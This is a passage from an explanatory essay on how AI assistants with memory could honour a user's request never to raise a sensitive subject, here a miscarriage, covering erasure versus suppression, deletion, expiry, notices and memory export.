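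Observer's *What Happens When Your A.I. Chat Lives on the Blockchain?* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further and argues that users should hold their whole memory in an encrypted store, on their own device or in a private cloud they choose, partly because a bankrupt company's chat histories could be sold like any other asset. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, would log who had access to what and when, but would not contain the messages. Even that log could be a problem for Nora, because an entry showing that she created a health boundary in May would be difficult to remove. The log would therefore have to leave out the type of data as well as its contents.

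### What to do when the request is ambiguous

Nora may close the app without choosing anything, and the assistant still has to behave somehow in her next chat. Let $q$ be the probability that a person who sends such a message wants deletion. Let $L_{\text{keep}}$ be the harm of keeping the details when the person wanted them deleted, and $L_{\text{erase}}$ the harm of erasing them when the person only wanted silence. Keeping them unmentioned is the better default if

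$$q\,L_{\text{keep}} < (1-q)\,L_{\text{erase}}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad q < \frac{L_{\text{erase}}}{L_{\text{keep}} + L_{\text{erase}}}.$$

If a wrong erasure is three times as bad as a wrong retention, the provider should keep the details unless more than 75% of such people want deletion. The studies above give no figure for this share, $q$, so the argument has to rest mostly on how bad the two harms are.

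Erasure is usually harder to correct than suppression. If the assistant keeps details that Nora wanted gone, she can still delete them the next day, but any details it erases are lost even if she wanted them.

Erasing only part of a story can also bring back an older version of it. Del Rosario had told his chatbot about the separation so that it would leave his wife out when planning a trip. If it had erased that but kept the earlier fact that he had a spouse, it might have booked her a seat. In a harmless example from *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026), a user describes three bicycles, later reports buying another, and then asks the assistant to forget the update but keep the earlier conversation. An assistant that complies has three bicycles on record again. In Nora's case, an assistant that erased the loss but kept the line about October would treat her as still pregnant, which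 is worse than erasing nothing.

There are good arguments for making full erasure the default. A user who sees no more mentions of the subject may believe that the information is gone. In the bicycle example, if the assistant answers that it doesn't remember the purchase, the user can't tell whether the information is gone or the assistant is only avoiding it. Nora might then lend her sister the laptop without hesitating. Defaults also tend to last, since many people never open their settings. And keeping the details suits a provider that wants more data, so its reasons for making retention the default deserve some suspicion.

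When a user says "Never bring this up again," they are explicitly asking for silence, so on balance the assistant should stop mentioning the subject at once and keep the details, provided it tells the user in the same reply that it hasn't deleted anything. If the user says "forget this" or "delete this," the assistant should instead confirm which information the user means and then erase it. TechRadar reports that Gemini already asks follow-up questions when a request to change its memory summary is unclear.

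That default has a legal difficulty, because Nora hasn't explicitly agreed to a new record about her health. Until she answers, the provider could mark the March chats and the saved memory so that the software doesn't retrieve them. The marks wouldn't contain the subject, but the assistant could still pick it up again from the clinic's next letter.

### Whether "delete all my data" includes the boundary

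Suppose Nora chose in May to keep a boundary, and in August she writes, "Delete all my data." If she is closing her account, the boundary is no longer needed and should be deleted with everything else. The choice is harder if she wants to keep using the assistant with an empty memory.

The provider should delete the boundary, even if keeping it might seem to be for Nora's own good. The British regulator lets marketing firms keep a suppression record when someone objects to advertising and asks for deletion in the same message. But Nora has asked only for deletion this time, and the boundary may be the most sensitive thing left. The provider should first warn her with a line such as "This includes the list of subjects you asked the assistant to avoid." She can untick a box to keep the list.

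The software should also delete the boundary last, once it has removed the chats, memories and indexes it can reach. ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" leaves past chats in place. If an operation like this deleted the boundary too, Nora would have the old material without the instruction to avoid it. If any of the earlier deletions fails, the boundary should stay until someone has fixed the problem.

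People can also remove a boundary by accident. Claude's "Reset memory" permanently deletes all memories, including project memories, and the reset can't be undone. Someone who resets memory to clear out old work notes would also lose any boundary saved there. A separate list of boundaries would avoid this. Pausing memory is less drastic, but Claude stops using everything in it, so a boundary kept there would have no effect until the user turned memory back on.

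### Confirming and renewing a boundary quietly

After Nora chooses, the assistant can reply "Done" and say no more about it. A language model might naturally write a longer acknowledgement with sympathy for her loss, but she has asked it not to do that.

Nora will probably want to know later whether the boundary still works. Asking about pregnancy wouldn't test it, because the assistant is allowed to answer when she raises the subject herself. A better check would be an entry on the settings page that shows only a date and "active" until she opens it. The provider could also run tests in the background, giving the assistant an invented letter from a clinic and checking whether the summary mentions it. Nora wouldn't need to see the letter or the result unless the test failed.

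Labels under the assistant's replies could undo some of this discretion. When Gemini uses information a person asked it to save, it usually lists "Your saved info" among the sources, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. This helps with a preference such as vegetarian recipes. If the same label appeared whenever a boundary shaped a reply, Nora would get a reminder each time the boundary worked. The software should leave boundaries out of these labels and show them only on the locked settings page.

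Regular reviews present a similar problem. For Claude Tag, a workplace assistant that shares its memory with everyone in a channel, Anthropic recommends a routine that reviews the memory and drops outdated entries, and suggests running it weekly. This works for notes about a software project, but reviewing Nora's boundary this way would bring up her pregnancy every week, in front of her colleagues if she had set the boundary in a shared channel.

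A provider could instead send every user the same occasional notice, such as "You can review your memory settings here", whether or not they have any boundaries. Someone reading over Nora's shoulder would learn nothing about her from it.

Major changes to the product justify an extra notice. Antena 3's *Google vrea să acceseze email-urile și pozele utilizatorilor pentru a-și personaliza AI-ul* reports a warning from Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, that a choice people think they are making today could have different implications tomorrow. If Nora set her boundary when the assistant could read only chats and email, and the provider later adds her photos, the boundary should cover the photos automatically, so that she doesn't have to set it again after the assistant shows her a picture from the spring. The notice can tell her that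 her existing choices apply to the new source.

### When the user raises the subject herself

When Nora asks about the doctor's form in November, the assistant should answer and then go back to avoiding the subject. But her question starts a new chat about the miscarriage, and the assistant could save a new memory from it.

Most current ways to keep a chat out of memory require planning. In Claude, a user has to turn memory off before sending the first message. An incognito chat also has to start as one, and the user can't convert it into an ordinary chat later. Nora may begin by asking how to register with a doctor and reach the question about previous pregnancies only on the second page of the form, when it is too late to change the setting.

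ChatGPT's option to lock a chat fits her case better. Messages that users send while a chat is locked don't personalize their regular chats. Locking doesn't remove anything ChatGPT has already remembered, and after a permanent unlock ChatGPT may use the whole conversation again. An assistant with a boundary could apply a similar lock automatically as soon as the user raises the barred subject, then help her with the form without saving anything from that part of the chat.

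If Nora erased the details in May but kept a boundary, the assistant won't save any dates she types for the form to memory. If she erased the boundary too, the assistant has no reason to treat the new chat differently, and it may record the miscarriage again.

The boundary should stay in place even if the user brings up the subject several times. Nora might ask about the form, a follow-up test and how to reply to a friend, and still not want the assistant to mention the miscarriage unprompted. Only a clear statement should lift the boundary, such as "You can talk about this again." If she seems to want that, for example if she says she is pregnant again and asks for weekly advice, the assistant can ask once whether she would like it to raise the new pregnancy. She has already brought up the subject, so the question doesn't break her boundary. The assistant could also offer to lift the boundary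 for the new pregnancy only and keep avoiding the earlier one.

### Whether boundaries should expire

Some boundaries would already expire under rules that companies wrote for other information. OKdiario reports that Google keeps Gemini's memories and the user's instructions for up to 18 months. If Nora saved her boundary there in May, it could be gone by November of the following year. Organizations that use Claude can set their own retention period. In some of them, Claude deletes a memory entry that nobody has updated within that period, and can also remove only parts of an entry.

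Deleting old entries is reasonable for most memories, since an assistant shouldn't still be planning meals around a marathon from two years ago. But a request to avoid a subject can be old and still apply, because the user has no reason to update it while it works. Losing part of such an entry could be worse than losing all of it. For example, if "Do not mention my pregnancy unless I ask" lost its first two words, it would mean roughly the opposite of what the user wanted.

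There are good reasons to let boundaries lapse. If Nora forgets she set one, the assistant could hold back something useful years later, when she has other children and no longer minds the subject. A boundary is also a sensitive record that the provider has to protect for as long as it exists, and it can't leak after it expires.

But she asked for "never", and she probably wouldn't notice an automatic expiry until the assistant mentioned the subject. Keeping a boundary the user no longer cares about is slightly inconvenient, but removing one that still matters could hurt them badly, and the provider can't tell which is the case without asking. A boundary should therefore last until the user removes it, though users should be able to set an end date when they create it. Someone who doesn't want to hear about an exam until the results come out could choose a date in August.

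If a law or its own policy requires a provider to delete boundaries after a fixed time, the provider should warn the user well before the date. A notice that reads "One of your settings expires next month" is enough, with a button to renew the setting without opening it.

A boundary can also get lost when someone switches assistants. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes an import tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which then writes a summary of their preferences, relationships and personal context for them to paste into Gemini. If Nora's old assistant had only suppressed the pregnancy, the summary might include it but leave out her request for silence, giving Gemini information she wanted to keep from it. Even if the summary included both, they would be in the same block of text, so she would have to read it through before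 pasting it. A safer export would leave out everything covered by a boundary and put the boundaries in a separate file, which she could pass on without opening or delete.
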